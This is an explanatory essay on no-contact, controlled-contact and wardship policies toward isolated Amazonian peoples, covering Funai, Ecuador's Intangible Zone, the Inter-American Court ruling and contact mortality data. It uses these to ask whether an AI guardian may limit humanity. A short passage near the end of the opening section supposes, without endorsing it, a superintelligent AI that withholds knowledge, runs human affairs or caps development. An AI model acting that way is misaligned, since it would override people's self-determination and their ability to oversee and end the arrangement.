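# Preservation or self-determination: what isolated peoples and protectorates show about an AI guardian of humanity

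## What does it mean to preserve a people or to let it decide?

Peoples in isolation are Indigenous groups that have no regular contact with the society around them, usually because they avoid it. Newspapers often call them "uncontacted", but this is rarely accurate because many of them, or their ancestors, met outsiders, suffered for it and withdrew. Most live in the Amazon rainforest and the Gran Chaco, a lowland further south. Nobody knows how many there are. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Indigenous Peoples in Voluntary Isolation and Initial Contact in the Americas* (2013) cites estimates of about 200 peoples and 10,000 individuals. ASU News' *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes* put the figure for South America at around 50 societies in 2015.

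The states that claim these peoples' land are far more powerful than they are. A state can forbid anyone to go near a people, or it can take charge of them. Under either policy, it may keep them alive while deciding what they get to know, do or become. Governments have long done both, and their record matters here because humanity could one day be the weaker party in a similar relationship with a powerful AI.

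Suppose 120 people live in an isolated valley. They hunt, plant manioc, speak a language nobody else understands, and lay crossed branches over the paths to warn strangers off. By the Commission's figures, an isolated people averages about fifty members, so this one is fairly large. A road crew is building towards them from a logging town and will arrive within a year or so. The government can stop the road. It can let the road come and send doctors in first. Or it can take over the valley's affairs through an official who holds the land, runs a school and decides who may enter or leave.

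### What there is to preserve

Preserving a people means making sure that something about it lasts, but it is hard to say what. It might be the lives of the 120 individuals, or the population as a group that continues to have children and count them as its own. It might be their way of life, including their language, hunting, beliefs and how they settle quarrels. Or it might be the ability to choose later, so that the valley's people or their grandchildren can still decide whether to open the path.

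One of these can easily be lost while the others survive. Suppose all 120 move to the logging town, get good medical care, marry townspeople and die old. Within two generations, the people would no longer exist as a distinct group. The Genocide Convention covers one version of this loss. It counts forcibly transferring a group's children to another group as genocide if the perpetrator intends to destroy the group, even if no child dies. Now suppose instead that a guard at the valley's mouth turns back every young person who walks out to look at the road. The language and customs might last for centuries, even though the people lost the ability to choose on the first day.

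A policy therefore has to rank these things, explicitly or not. The UN Human Rights Council's *Draft Guidelines on the Protection of Indigenous Peoples in Voluntary Isolation* (2009) rank them explicitly. Their ultimate aim is to safeguard the lives of individuals and peoples, together with their cultures, but when a people's choice to stay isolated conflicts with a state's attempt to protect that people's health, the choice comes first. If measles reached the valley and the people still refused doctors, the doctors would have to stay out. Anyone who ranks individual lives first will find that rule very hard to accept.

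Some reasons for preserving a culture are about its value to outsiders. The guidelines describe cultural diversity as "a valuable public good for humanity", and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights likewise counts the loss of a culture as a loss to all humankind. Taken alone, these reasons would justify keeping the valley as it is even if everyone in it wanted a change. But the guidelines and the Commission also consider the people's own decision.

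### What it means for a people to decide

Self-determination is a people's right to decide its own political status and pursue its own development. The wording comes from Article 1 of both International Covenants on human rights, and the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples repeats it. Because the right covers development, a people may change as well as stay the same.

Under the UN guidelines, a people that nobody may speak to exercises this right by staying away. It takes part in no consultation and gives no consent, and outsiders must read that as a refusal. The Inter-American Commission looks for two signs, that the people visibly rejects strangers on its land and that it has decided to remain apart. The crossed branches would count as a refusal. Both bodies therefore conclude that only the people itself should initiate contact, and the guidelines treat any other contact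 as a violation of human rights.

The word "decide" is the weak point. The guidelines describe isolation as "not a voluntary choice but a survival strategy", but later call the decision to remain isolated the highest expression of self-determination. These claims are hard to reconcile. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights at least addresses the problem. It argues that a decision people make partly under outside pressure still expresses their autonomy, and it separates this from isolation that others impose. Its example is two Tolupan communities in Honduras, where people linked to the lumber trade had driven residents out and burned some of their homes. The Commission treated this as exclusion that the state had a duty to remedy, not as a choice to respect. That distinction seems right, though it leaves open what people in the valley would choose if none of them were afraid.

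The valley's freedom also differs from the freedom of each person in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, a people holds the right of self-determination as a group, and that right can't be reduced to its members' rights to run their own lives. Suppose the elders agree to keep the branches up, but a woman of nineteen with a sick baby wants to walk to the road and look for a doctor. The encyclopedia reports that the philosopher Will Kymlicka is sympathetic to group rights as protection against the outside world but reluctant to let a group use them against its own members. On that view, the valley may not stop her from leaving, even though it may keep the road out.

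Others worry less about the conflict. Taking power away from the group for the young woman's sake assumes that the state would serve her better, which some philosophers question. Holder, in *Self-determination as a basic human right*, points out that the draft of the UN Declaration treated the freedom of peoples and the human rights of individuals as necessary to each other, though they are usually assumed to compete. If loggers take the valley's land, for example, the young woman loses most of what she might have chosen between. But Holder's point does not settle what should happen when she sets out.

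Whether a people can have rights as a group depends partly on what a right is. Some philosophers hold that only a being capable of choice can have rights, and one of them, Adina Preda, concludes that a group needs a procedure for deciding together before it can have any. Others hold that having interests is enough. On this second theory, a scattered people with no council can have rights, but if the valley's right rests on its interests, an outsider can claim to know those interests and serve them without asking anyone.

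### Keeping things from a people, and ruling it

A guardian is a more powerful outsider that claims the right to decide for a weaker people, for that people's good. A guardian can limit a people by keeping things from it or by governing it.

A no-contact policy is a state's rule that nobody may approach an isolated people, combined with protection of its land. The rule restricts outsiders such as loggers, missionaries and tourists, but it also affects the isolated people, who receive neither antibiotics nor news of plans for a road.

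Wardship is a form of rule in which a guardian has legal authority over a people's land, money, movement or families. The comparison of a people to a ward entered American law in 1831 with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cherokee Nation v. State of Georgia*. Georgia had passed laws to abolish Cherokee law, parcel out Cherokee territory and stop Cherokees from testifying in most cases that involved a white person. The Cherokees asked the Court to restrain the state. The Court gave them no remedy, ruling that they were not a foreign state and so could not bring the case there. It suggested the name "domestic dependent nations" and said that their relation to the United States resembled "that of a ward to his guardian", although the Cherokees had a working government with a written constitution and courts, as well as schools.

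Either method can be paternalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and only because one believes this will improve their welfare or otherwise promote their good. Withholding information that the person has a right to counts as interference, and the person may not know it is happening.

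Whether stopping the road is paternalistic under those conditions depends on facts about the valley that outsiders cannot easily check. If its people want to be left alone, the state is interfering only with the road builders, so stopping the road is not paternalistic. If they would welcome a doctor and officials keep doctors out to protect their culture, all three conditions hold, even if nobody in the valley ever learns that doctors exist. The two cases look identical from a surveillance plane. If the government takes over the valley because it wants the timber, that is not paternalism, even if it claims in its decree to be acting for the people's welfare.

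There is a milder form, soft paternalism, which permits interference only to find out whether a person is acting knowingly and freely. John Stuart Mill's example was a man about to step onto a damaged bridge: hold him back until he understands the danger, then let him choose. (A different complaint against guardians, domination, concerns having power over someone at all, however gently one uses it.)

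### Four arrangements

The other two arrangements are controlled contact and self-government. In controlled contact, outsiders plan and start the contact. The anthropologists Kim Hill and Robert Walker proposed it in *Science* in 2015, arguing that loggers, miners and drug smugglers will reach isolated peoples anyway. As ASU News describes the plan, medical staff and cultural translators would be ready to stay for at least a year, with enough food and a reliable way to monitor people's health. Under self-government, a people runs its own affairs on its own land and deals with outsiders on terms it has agreed to.

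| Arrangement | Who decides | What the people goes without | Can the people end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | The state decides that nobody goes in; the people decides whether to come out | Visitors, medicine, trade goods, news | Yes, by approaching outsiders, but the state can end it too |
| Controlled contact | The outside team picks the date and the first terms | The option of staying apart | Hardly: it can withdraw again, but it cannot undo the meeting or an infection |
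| Wardship | The guardian | Control over land, money, movement or family life | Only if the guardian or a court agrees |
| Self-government | The people | Nothing by rule, though money and services may depend on the state | Yes: it can seek closer ties or looser ones |

In the valley, stopping the road protects the way of life and keeps the later choice open, but it doesn't help a child who already has an infected wound. Sending doctors is meant to protect individual lives, though it takes evidence to know whether it saves more of them than isolation does, and it permanently ends the isolation. Taking over the valley's affairs might keep the population fed and growing, but the way of life and any later choice would then depend on what the official thinks of them.

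The entry for no contact in the last column has a recent example. Rao's *Uncontacted Indigenous tribe makes a rare request for food* (2026) reported that isolated Awá people in Brazil asked the government for food in late 2026, probably because their forest was being destroyed. ABC News' *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety* (2026) described growing threats to their territory. So an isolated people can open relations itself, although it is hard to decide freely when hungry. The state can also move first. In November 2026 the Peruvian government decided to reconsider protections for the Mashco Piro, another isolated people, and Indigenous leaders warned that this could open the forest to loggers, according to ABC News' *Peru's move to reconsider protections for Mashco Piro raises fears* (2026).

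### Is "isolate or integrate" a false choice?

Many defenders of Indigenous rights reject the common view that outsiders must either leave Indigenous peoples alone or bring them into modern society. In a 2012 exchange in the *New York Review of Books*, Stephen Corry, the director of the campaign group Survival International, called isolation and integration "entirely false options". He argued for self-determination, which he thought meaningless unless others respect a people's right to its land. John Terborgh, who had spent fifty years living with or near such peoples, agreed that they should have self-determination but doubted that they would get it. He argued that Canada could grant its First Nations real autonomy because it has the rule of law and no advancing frontier of settlers, whereas the Amazon has gold miners and smugglers who bribe officials and sometimes kill.

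Controlled contact drew the same objection three years later. Feather (2015) wrote in *Isolated tribes*, a letter to *Science*, that peoples who choose isolation, rather than academics or governments, should decide their future, including if, when and how contact happens. Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone* quotes a platform of Peruvian Indigenous federations that called such proposals arrogant and irresponsible. It also says outsiders should keep loggers and miners off the land, improve public health in the surrounding areas, and train emergency teams who step in only once contact has begun.

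In the essay *No Contact*, Malik objects that Brazil's isolation policy lets the government decide what is good for the tribes and gives the tribes no say. Readers replied that the policy restricts only outsiders, and that many isolated groups live within a few days' walk of a large settlement and could come out whenever they liked. Malik answered that the policy's architect, Sydney Possuelo, objected even to peaceful contact because it would destroy native culture. Both sides have a point, because officials can block a road into a tribe's valley for different reasons. An official who blocks it so that the tribe can decide for itself will help anyone who walks out, while one who wants the culture to stay as it is will be sorry to see anyone leave.

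The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has since sided with the first official. The court's *For the First Time, the I/A Court H.R. Rules on the Scope* (2025) announced its first judgment on peoples in isolation, which held Ecuador responsible for violating the rights of the Tagaeri and Taromenane, including self-determination and collective property. The court treated no contact as a form of self-determination and added that this "doesn't mean abandoning this population to its fate", as quoted in Mongabay's *Ecuador must improve conditions for uncontacted Indigenous communities, human rights court rules* (2025). Ecuador has to enlarge the protected zone and monitor it for intruders.

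Land rights are a third option and the strongest in principle, which even Terborgh conceded. For the valley, they would mean legal title to the land, a road routed elsewhere because the land has owners, vaccinations in the logging town, and a medical team that waits to be asked. But 120 people with crossed branches cannot hold back a road crew. The state still has to do that for them, and Terborgh doubted whether it would. Feather noted that Peru's government had opened roughly a third of one such people's protected area to gas extraction. Land rights change what the stronger party is meant to use its power for, but the weaker party still depends on that power just as much.

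### The same question about an AI

The philosopher Norman Geras, whom Malik quotes, reversed the positions. He imagined human beings on a distant world, far ahead of us in technology, who have detected us and could visit, and asked whether they owe it to us to stay away or to share what they know. If we replace those distant humans with a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, humanity is in the position of the people in the valley. An AI guardian is a hypothetical AI powerful enough to protect humanity and to enforce limits on it. It might withhold dangerous knowledge, run our affairs, or impose a cap on development, which limits what humanity may become or build rather than banning a particular act. May such an AI keep humanity safe by limiting what humanity does or becomes? As with the valley, much depends on which part of humanity the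 AI is keeping safe and on whether humanity could end the arrangement.

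## How do no-contact policies work?

### From gifts to distance

For most of the twentieth century, Brazil tried to protect isolated peoples by making contact with them. The government's Indian Protection Service, set up in 1910, sent expeditions into the forest to leave out metal tools and other gifts until a group came forward to take them. In 1967, after reports that officials had abused the peoples in their charge, the government replaced the Service with a new agency, Funai. Amorim, who was a coordinator there, writes in *Povos indígenas isolados no Brasil e a política indigenista desenvolvida para efetivação* that the old expeditions usually aimed only to make contact and to bring large areas into the economy.

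Funai continued in much the same way during the 1970s, when the government was building highways through the Amazon. It contacted the Panará in 1973 because the road from Cuiabá to Santarém was going to cut their land in half. Most of them soon died, largely of diseases caught from outsiders. Indigenous Peoples in Brazil's *Isolated groups* gives 87 survivors out of 400, while Amorim puts the loss at two-thirds. The Waimiri Atroari, whose land was in the path of another highway, fell from about 3,000 people to 500.

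In June 1987 Sydney Possuelo organised a meeting of Funai's contact specialists to discuss what had happened to the peoples they had contacted. The specialists decided that Funai would contact a group only if it was in danger, and would no longer do so to clear the way for a road or a dam. Possuelo took charge of a new unit for isolated peoples and ran it, with some breaks, until Funai's president dismissed him in 2006. The rule left Funai to judge when a people was in enough danger to need contact it had not asked for, so it was narrower than Amorim's account of the change as respect for the peoples' own will.

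### Finding a people without meeting it

A state must know roughly where a people lives before it can close the land around them. The search starts when someone reports a sign such as footprints or a clearing where no village should be. Funai then opens a record, searches archives and satellite images, and sends teams to look from the air and on foot. The teams map any abandoned camps, leftover food, paths, tools and traps they find. After some years the map shows where the group hunts and how it moves, though nobody has spoken to it.

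Funai grades its records of isolated groups as "information", "under study" or "confirmed", and it confirms a group only when a team finds signs that leave no doubt. In May 2016, according to Amorim, it had 103 records, 26 of them confirmed. The unconfirmed records had nearly doubled in ten years, from 41 to 77. Checking them is slow. Funai's *Relatório de monitoramento trimestral* describes a project for five expeditions a year and lists five between January and September 2020. Two of these went to the same territory, and one was a flight over Massaco, the first area Brazil set aside for an isolated people without contacting them.

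The next step is to close the land, mainly through an order called a restriction of use, with which Funai suspends all economic activity in an area, according to Brasil de Fato. The government can later make the protection permanent by marking out an Indigenous territory, but this may take decades. Funai confirmed the Kawahiva of the Pardo River in 1999, the justice ministry formally declared their land in 2016, and the procedure was still unfinished when Amorim wrote later that year. Another 17 reported groups were living outside any Indigenous territory, in regions that were losing forest quickly. Peoples that hide well wait longer for protection because they leave fewer traces.

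Once the land is closed, Funai guards it from bases inside the territories, where staff control who comes in, patrol with other agencies and talk to the neighbours. The isolated people often know the base is there. On the upper Envira river, near the border with Peru, one group stayed around a base on and off for more than twenty years. Its members quietly took crops from the garden and sometimes attacked the staff, who did not try to talk to them.

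Isolated people have no immunity to many common infections, and guards do not stop these from spreading. The most likely source is people who live or work nearby. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights therefore counts preventive measures in neighbouring settlements, such as protective health cordons, as part of a state's duty to isolated peoples. In practice this means vaccinating the neighbours and treating them promptly when they fall ill.

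The last step is a plan for when isolation ends anyway. According to an undated presentation by Funai, this can happen when the people seek a relationship, when neighbours seek one with them, or when Funai steps in because it cannot otherwise reverse a threat to the group's survival. An epidemic would be one such threat. In 2014 six Korubo, from a people in the Javari Valley, came into contact with outsiders, with their Kanamary neighbours involved. A month later Funai went to find the other fifteen members of the group, taking along Matis, Kanamary and Korubo who already lived in contact to help interpret. The team diagnosed three cases of malaria, and the newly contacted Korubo said that others had recently died. According to *A «halfway» policy*, Brazil made health measures part of its work after contact only with the change of 1987.

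### Peru's exception and Ecuador's boundary

In 2012 the UN human rights office turned much of this practice into guidelines, after consultations in seven South American countries. The guidelines recommend two zones, one around the other. Outsiders may not enter the inner zone, and its extent should depend on where the people live and travel rather than on what they possess. The outer zone is a buffer where some economic activity can continue under strict controls to prevent accidental contact. States may monitor a people permanently if they do so without making contact. The guidelines also warn against assuming that a people that avoids outsiders now will always want to.

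States are free to ignore guidelines, and national laws vary widely. Venezuela does not officially recognise that it has any isolated peoples, and Paraguay has no specific law for protecting their land. Peru does have one, Law 28736 of 2006, under which the government first recognises that a people is present and then creates an Indigenous reserve for it. Article 5 makes the reserves "intangible", so outsiders may not settle in them or, as a rule, exploit their resources. But the same article permits extraction of a resource if the state considers it a public necessity. The protection is therefore weakest where there are valuable resources underground, such as the gas in Feather's example.

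In 1999 a presidential decree in Ecuador created the Tagaeri Taromenane Intangible Zone, named after two isolated peoples of the wider Waorani group, and permanently banned all extraction there. Officials had 120 days to define its boundaries but took until January 2007, and for more than five of those years there was no commission to do the work. The 2007 decree added a buffer ten kilometres wide and banned mining concessions and commercial logging in it. After a referendum, the government enlarged the zone in 2019 to 8,185 square kilometres.

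Ecuador's constitution also forbids extraction on the land of isolated peoples (Article 57), but Article 407 allows it in protected and intangible areas if the president requests it and the National Assembly declares it in the national interest. The Assembly made such a declaration in October 2013 for oil blocks 31 and 43, whose southern edges lie in the buffer. It excluded drilling in the Intangible Zone but not in the buffer.

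### The judgment against Ecuador

These facts came before the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in *Caso Pueblos Indígenas Tagaeri y Taromenane Vs. Ecuador* (2024), which the Court decided on 4 September 2024 and notified to the parties on 13 March 2025. The judges held that the principle of no contact, which they saw as a form of self-determination, should guide everything a state does about isolated peoples. A government must therefore take the precautions needed to avoid contact and keep others from overriding a people's decision to remain isolated.

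#### Consent from people nobody may ask

A state must normally consult an Indigenous people before it approves a project that affects its land. Ecuador could not consult the Tagaeri and Taromenane without breaking the rule against contact. In an earlier case, about the U'wa people of Colombia, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had held that a people opposes a project if it refuses to take part in a consultation offered in good faith. In the Ecuador case, the Court held that the consultation requirement needs adapting, and that the state must take the decision to remain isolated "into account", act with precaution and keep its measures proportionate. It did not quite say that isolation is the same kind of refusal as in the U'wa case.

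Inside an intangible zone, the standard is much closer to a veto. The Court allows exceptions there only if the law states them clearly and they serve to protect the isolated people better or to deal with an emergency. Raising oil revenue does neither, so a clause like Peru's public necessity exception seems unlikely to pass. Outside the zone, a government still has to weigh competing interests, so a group's protection depends heavily on where the boundary runs.

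The Commission had wanted Ecuador to go further and register the land as the peoples' own property, which would have brought the case closer to the land rights that Corry and Terborgh both favoured. The Court declined because a title needs a named owner, and nobody knows how many isolated groups there are, what they call themselves or who could represent them. Under Ecuadorian law, a private title might also have ended the constitutional ban on extraction. The state therefore keeps the land closed unless the peoples decide to come forward and claim it.

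#### Oil

The Court's most contested step was to apply the precautionary principle to contact. The principle comes from environmental law, where it means that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious harm. Even if nobody could prove that drilling would affect the isolated peoples, Ecuador had to take effective measures against serious or irreversible damage, which in this case meant contact itself.

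Ecuador failed this test on blocks 31 and 43. State patrols had found signs of isolated people south of the blocks in 2018, and the human rights secretariat warned the environment ministry the next year that activity near the buffer could affect them. Ecuador gave the Court no evidence that anyone had considered this before issuing permits. The oil companies had rules of conduct for meeting isolated people, but these applied only after an encounter or after someone had found signs of the group. In August 2023, almost 59 per cent of Ecuadorian voters chose to leave block 43's oil in the ground, and the Court ordered the government to carry out their decision.

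The Armadillo field raised a different problem because it lay outside the zone and the buffer. Ecuador suspended seismic surveys there in January 2009 after reports that isolated people were present. A technical report recommended stopping permanently, and in January 2010 the environment ministry again found evidence of isolated people. The government ordered an environmental audit, but the company refused because the field was not in the protected area. In April 2010 the minister for natural resources agreed and told the company it should be allowed to operate without interruption. The people's movements did not match the mapped boundaries. The Court found that Ecuador needed a way to adjust the boundary as its evidence changed, and it ordered a technical commission to evaluate the zone.

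#### Attacks

In May 2003 nine Waorani men killed between 12 and 26 Taromenane, and in April 2006 attackers killed an unknown number more. On 5 March 2013 Taromenane men speared an elderly Waorani couple, Ompore and Buganey. Others warned the government that the couple's relatives might take revenge. Officials came to the area but took no concrete action. On 30 March between 12 and 18 of the relatives attacked a Taromenane group and carried off two small girls. They killed between 30 and 50 people, which is about the size of an average isolated people. Oil crews carried out none of these attacks.

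The Court held Ecuador responsible for failing to prevent the third massacre. By then the government knew of an immediate danger, had a protection plan and could act, yet it made no attempt suited to Waorani society to stop the relatives from retaliating. The Court had too little information about what the state could have done to prevent the first two massacres, so it did not hold Ecuador responsible for failing to prevent them.

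### What the dissenting judges objected to

Three of the seven judges dissented from parts of the judgment. Humberto Sierra Porto thought that Ecuador had done what one could reasonably ask by creating a zone, a buffer, control posts and patrols. On his reading, the majority had turned a duty to take precautions into a duty to succeed by treating every intrusion as proof of a violation. Boundaries that keep moving would also be unfair to the farmers and other Indigenous communities who live next to them. And if the mere possibility of an isolated group's presence is enough to require protection, a state might have to ban drilling anywhere such a group could one day turn up.

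Sierra Porto also argued that the Court had condemned Ecuador for harm that never occurred, since nobody had exploited the two blocks. That is hard to reconcile with the majority's statement that the 2023 vote halted exploration and exploitation at the Ishpingo field. The worry about limitless precaution is more serious. But the majority had evidence of more than a bare possibility, because the state's own patrols had reported signs of isolated people near the blocks and its ministry had reported them at Armadillo.

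The other objections were about law and evidence. Auz argues in *The Justiciability of the Precautionary Principle in the Tagaeri and Taromenane* that the Court made precaution an enforceable obligation, whereas courts had mostly used it to help interpret other rules. Judge Patricia Pérez Goldberg complained that the majority never explained how a principle the Court had so far tied to life, health and personal integrity could extend to collective property. Hernández López (2024), in *Voto parcialmente disidente*, disagreed with the findings on living conditions and on the 2013 deaths. The Court had no testimony from the isolated peoples, so it relied partly on what oil had done to neighbouring Indigenous groups. Auz reports that Hernández López thought this risky without proper anthropological studies, because the neighbours live differently and are sometimes the isolated peoples' rivals.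 Given the massacres of 2003 and 2013, this is a fair point. It shows how little anyone can prove about the isolated peoples, but it does not show that they were safe from the oil industry.

### How many groups are under threat?

*Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), by Survival International, a campaign group that opposes all forced contact, is the widest survey so far. It counts at least 196 isolated peoples or groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. About 95 per cent live in the Amazon. The rest are in the Chaco, Indonesia and West Papua, and India's Andaman and Nicobar Islands, where the Sentinelese live.

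| Threat | Share or number of groups, by Survival's count |
|---|---|
| Any extraction or exploitation of resources | 96 per cent |
| Logging | nearly 65 per cent |
| Mining | more than 40 per cent |
| Drug gangs | more than 30 per cent |
| Agribusiness | more than 20 per cent |
| Missionaries | more than one in six |
| Government-backed infrastructure | at least 38 groups |

The categories overlap, since loggers open tracks that miners and ranchers then use. PBS News' *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* (2025) took its headline from the report's starkest claim, that almost half of the groups could disappear within ten years if present activity continues. That forecast comes from a campaigning organisation. The total number of groups is also less certain than it looks, because Survival's figure for Brazil is more than four times the number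 that Funai had confirmed in 2016, though not far above Funai's full list of records. The ranking of the threats is more credible because it agrees with what the Court found in Ecuador and what Funai's staff found in Brazil.

### Is the policy at fault, or its enforcement?

Survival International says that laws are "worthless without enforcement", and much of the record supports this. In 2008 an isolated family killed a logger, Mariano Castellanos, inside Ecuador's Intangible Zone, where he had no right to be. Working control posts might have saved him. The seven-year delay in drawing the boundary and the failure to act in March 2013 were also failures to carry out existing policy. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights similarly found that Ecuador's rules met the required standard on their face, but that the government had not carried them out effectively, so illegal loggers kept getting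 in. Three Ecuadorian organisations, whose report the judgment quotes, blamed frequent staff changes and contradictions between ministries.

Brazil's experience supports the same conclusion. Funai closed its base on the upper Envira in 2011, after drug traffickers had repeatedly invaded the area and other agencies had given it little support. Three years later, the group that had lived near the base made contact at a village downstream, and its members showed officials their gunshot scars. Amorim believes the closure may have contributed to the contact. Funai shut six bases between 2012 and 2015 for lack of staff and money, leaving 27. President Jair Bolsonaro's government later promoted mining and farming on the frontier and supported missionaries who wanted to reach isolated groups. These events mostly show what happens when a state stops guarding the land, not that guarding it does not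 work.

Even perfect enforcement would not have prevented some of these failures, because the rules themselves were at fault. They set fixed boundaries around people who move, and the Armadillo field was outside the protected area. They also made exceptions for valuable resources, and the National Assembly used a procedure in the constitution to open blocks 31 and 43 to oil companies. Finally, the rules stopped at national borders, and the people on the Envira may have been fleeing in part from logging that was legal in Peru.

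Keeping people out of a forest full of timber and gold costs money every year, and the people who benefit cannot vote, protest or go to court when a government cuts the budget. A policy that works only if every government is conscientious is fragile, even if each lapse counts as poor enforcement. Hill and Walker's proposal for controlled contact starts from roughly this point. But their plan also needs a state that will pay for doctors and stay for at least a year, and a government that abandons a guard post may well abandon a clinic too.

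Because isolated peoples cannot go to court themselves, the Court found that others must have broad standing to sue on their behalf, and it ordered Ecuador to provide a legal remedy. Who should sue for them is less clear. Ângela Katxuyana, an Indigenous speaker quoted in *Instrumentos de promoção das políticas para povos indígenas isolados*, rejects the idea that isolated peoples concern only the state, because "we are talking about the lives of our relatives". Relatives and neighbours often know the forest best and report intruders first, but the Waorani who attacked in Ecuador in 2013 were relatives and neighbours too.

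A review of the Mashco Piro's protections began in Peru in November 2026. If it opens their forest to loggers, the guards will have no protections there left to enforce, and anyone who challenges the decision will have to act on the Mashco Piro's behalf without being able to consult them.

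## Does isolation or managed contact save more lives?

Hill and Walker propose controlled contact because they think fewer people would die with a prepared medical team than under isolation, counting those who die when loggers or smugglers reach them first. Their critics think isolation is safer wherever a state guards the land. Researchers have tried to settle the question with censuses, satellite pictures and records of epidemics, most of which were collected for other purposes.

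### Why first contact kills

Measles needs a steady supply of people who have never had it, which births provide in a large city. In a village of 120, the virus infects nearly everyone and then dies out. It may not return for decades, and by then most of the people who became immune have died. Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015), in *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, explain that each outbreak in such a place is therefore much like the first. Adults are as susceptible as children, so people of every age fall ill together.

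Genetic similarity may also weaken isolated peoples' immune defences, as some researchers suspect, but several studies found that Indigenous Amazonians produce normal antibodies once they are exposed to a disease or vaccinated. In 1980 researchers tested the blood of Panará who had survived the contact of 1973. None had antibodies against the flu viruses that circulated before Funai began approaching them in 1967, but 55 per cent had antibodies against more recent ones (Rodrigues, Albertoni and Mendonça, 2020, *Better alone than in bad company*). The Panará had lacked exposure, which a vaccine can provide.

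Infection also endangers people by leaving them too ill to get food. Reis and Albertoni (2017), in *Questões epidemiológicas e desafios no atendimento aos chamados povos isolados*, report that the Korubo they helped treat in 2014 and 2015 all had respiratory infections within three days. Fevers reached 39°C, and at least three patients each year showed signs of pneumonia. The Korubo told the team that they had never before been too ill to get out of their hammocks, hunt or go to their gardens. A people that stores no food soon goes hungry if nobody can do these things, and hungry patients recover less well. During a flu epidemic in an Arara village in 1981, a Funai agent found a boy of about seven and one woman feeding everybody else.

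Basic nursing can save many people, even without a cure. During a measles epidemic in the Xingu region of Brazil in 1954, 9.6 per cent of the patients who received some care died, compared with 26.8 per cent of those who received none. Patients were not randomly assigned to receive care, so care may not explain the whole difference.

### How many people die?

Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill collected accounts of 117 epidemics in 59 Indigenous societies between 1875 and 2008. The epidemics killed more than 11,000 people, mostly through measles, influenza and malaria. The average epidemic killed 25 per cent of a population in a year. The median was 18 per cent, or 32 deaths in a group of 180, and the range was from under 1 per cent to 97 per cent.

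Death rates fell over the period, and they also fell the longer a people had been in contact. The average epidemic struck 18 years after first contact, so the 25 per cent figure does not describe first contact alone. The researchers' model, fitted to both trends, gives a death rate of 24 per cent a year for a contact in 1963 and 10 per cent for one in 2015.

The case for controlled contact depends most on the 10 per cent figure, which is much the less reliable of the two. The calendar year on its own accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between epidemics (an R² of 0.19), so the date is a poor guide to how bad any particular epidemic will be. Only four of the epidemics happened after 2000, and two of those were hepatitis, probably of a kind that rarely kills. No society in the data made its first peaceful contact after 1987, so the figure for 2015 extends the trend 28 years past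 the last case. The 10 per cent is also an estimate for contact in general, because the researchers did not separate contacts that doctors planned from those that loggers made by accident.

Kim Hill's own field experience is more direct evidence of what care can do. Hill arrived within weeks of several first contacts and concluded that a team can bring deaths close to zero if it treats people around the clock and feeds them. In 1978 missionaries and anthropologists did this for a band of 25 Northern Ache in Paraguay, injecting antibiotics when infections turned into pneumonia. One person died. The next year a missionary family contacted the 35 Ache of Puerto Barra, and it was still caring for them in 2015. None of the 35 died as a result of contact.

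In other cases, people died after their carers left. Catholic missionaries looked after an Ache community for a year in 1975 and then went on holiday, and many people died. Missionaries gave the Yora of Peru good care for up to six months, but dozens of Yora died within a few weeks of the missionaries going on leave. Walker and colleagues conclude that a team must be ready to stay for "years or even decades". That is much longer than the year or more that Hill and Walker asked for in *Science* a few months earlier. Few governments have kept such a commitment in a remote forest.

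### Collapse and regrowth

Epidemics are only one cause of a people's decline, so a count of survivors years later captures more of the damage. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) used censuses of Brazil's 238 contacted Indigenous societies. The 24 societies that were counted at contact and again within twenty years shrank by 43 per cent on average and reached their lowest point between eight and nine years after contact.

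Most of these peoples then grew by about 4 per cent a year, among the fastest rates recorded in any human population. Epidemics kill mainly infants and the old, so many of the survivors were of childbearing age. Some of the growth also came from immigration and from groups merging. At 4 per cent a year, a people that had lost 43 per cent of its population would regain its old size in about 14 years, roughly 23 years after contact.

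But the censuses cover only societies that survived, so those that died out don't lower the average growth rate. The same researchers estimate that about three-quarters of the societies that lived in Brazil when Europeans arrived have disappeared. In simulations of the century after contact, groups of two almost always died out, and groups of more than 500 almost never did. An average decline would reduce the valley of 120 people to 68, while the median society in the censuses had 108 people at its lowest.

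In *Uncontacted Tribes Don't Need the Protection of Western Anthropologists*, published in Truthout, Stephen Corry called "population crash" a euphemism for avoidable suffering and death. He pointed out that Indigenous North Americans still suffer from poor health, early death and suicide, although their numbers have grown. His objection is fair, because regrowth shows that a people can survive contact but doesn't make up for the deaths.

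One finding by Hamilton and colleagues complicates the case for isolation. In 22 cases, they had an estimate of a population's size from before peaceful contact, on average 45 years earlier. These populations had been 5.5 times larger than they were at contact. The early estimates must be rough, but they suggest that peoples the state regards as isolated can lose most of their members to raids and to diseases that arrive through neighbours, without officials noticing.

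### Can a satellite tell whether a people is dying out?

If isolated peoples are shrinking even without contact, waiting to make contact is dangerous. In *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016) tried to find out whether they are shrinking by measuring the forest gardens that eight isolated groups had cleared over 10 to 14 years. They measured the cleared area from satellite data, checked it against sharper images, and estimated population by assuming about nine people per hectare.

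Only one group, in the Brazilian state of Acre, was both large and clearly growing. It had about 50 hectares of gardens and perhaps 400 people, and some of them came out and shot arrows at passing aircraft. The other seven groups had between 2.6 and 13.3 hectares each, or fewer than 120 people. One of these, in Ecuador, was clearing slightly more each year but remained tiny. The other six showed no trend. The researchers classed all seven as critically endangered and suggested a rule for governments:

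| | Population growing | Population not growing |
|---|---|---|
| Contact would be well organised | Keep the isolation and watch from a distance | Make contact |
| Contact would be poorly organised | Keep the isolation and watch from a distance | Improve protection and the plan for contact |

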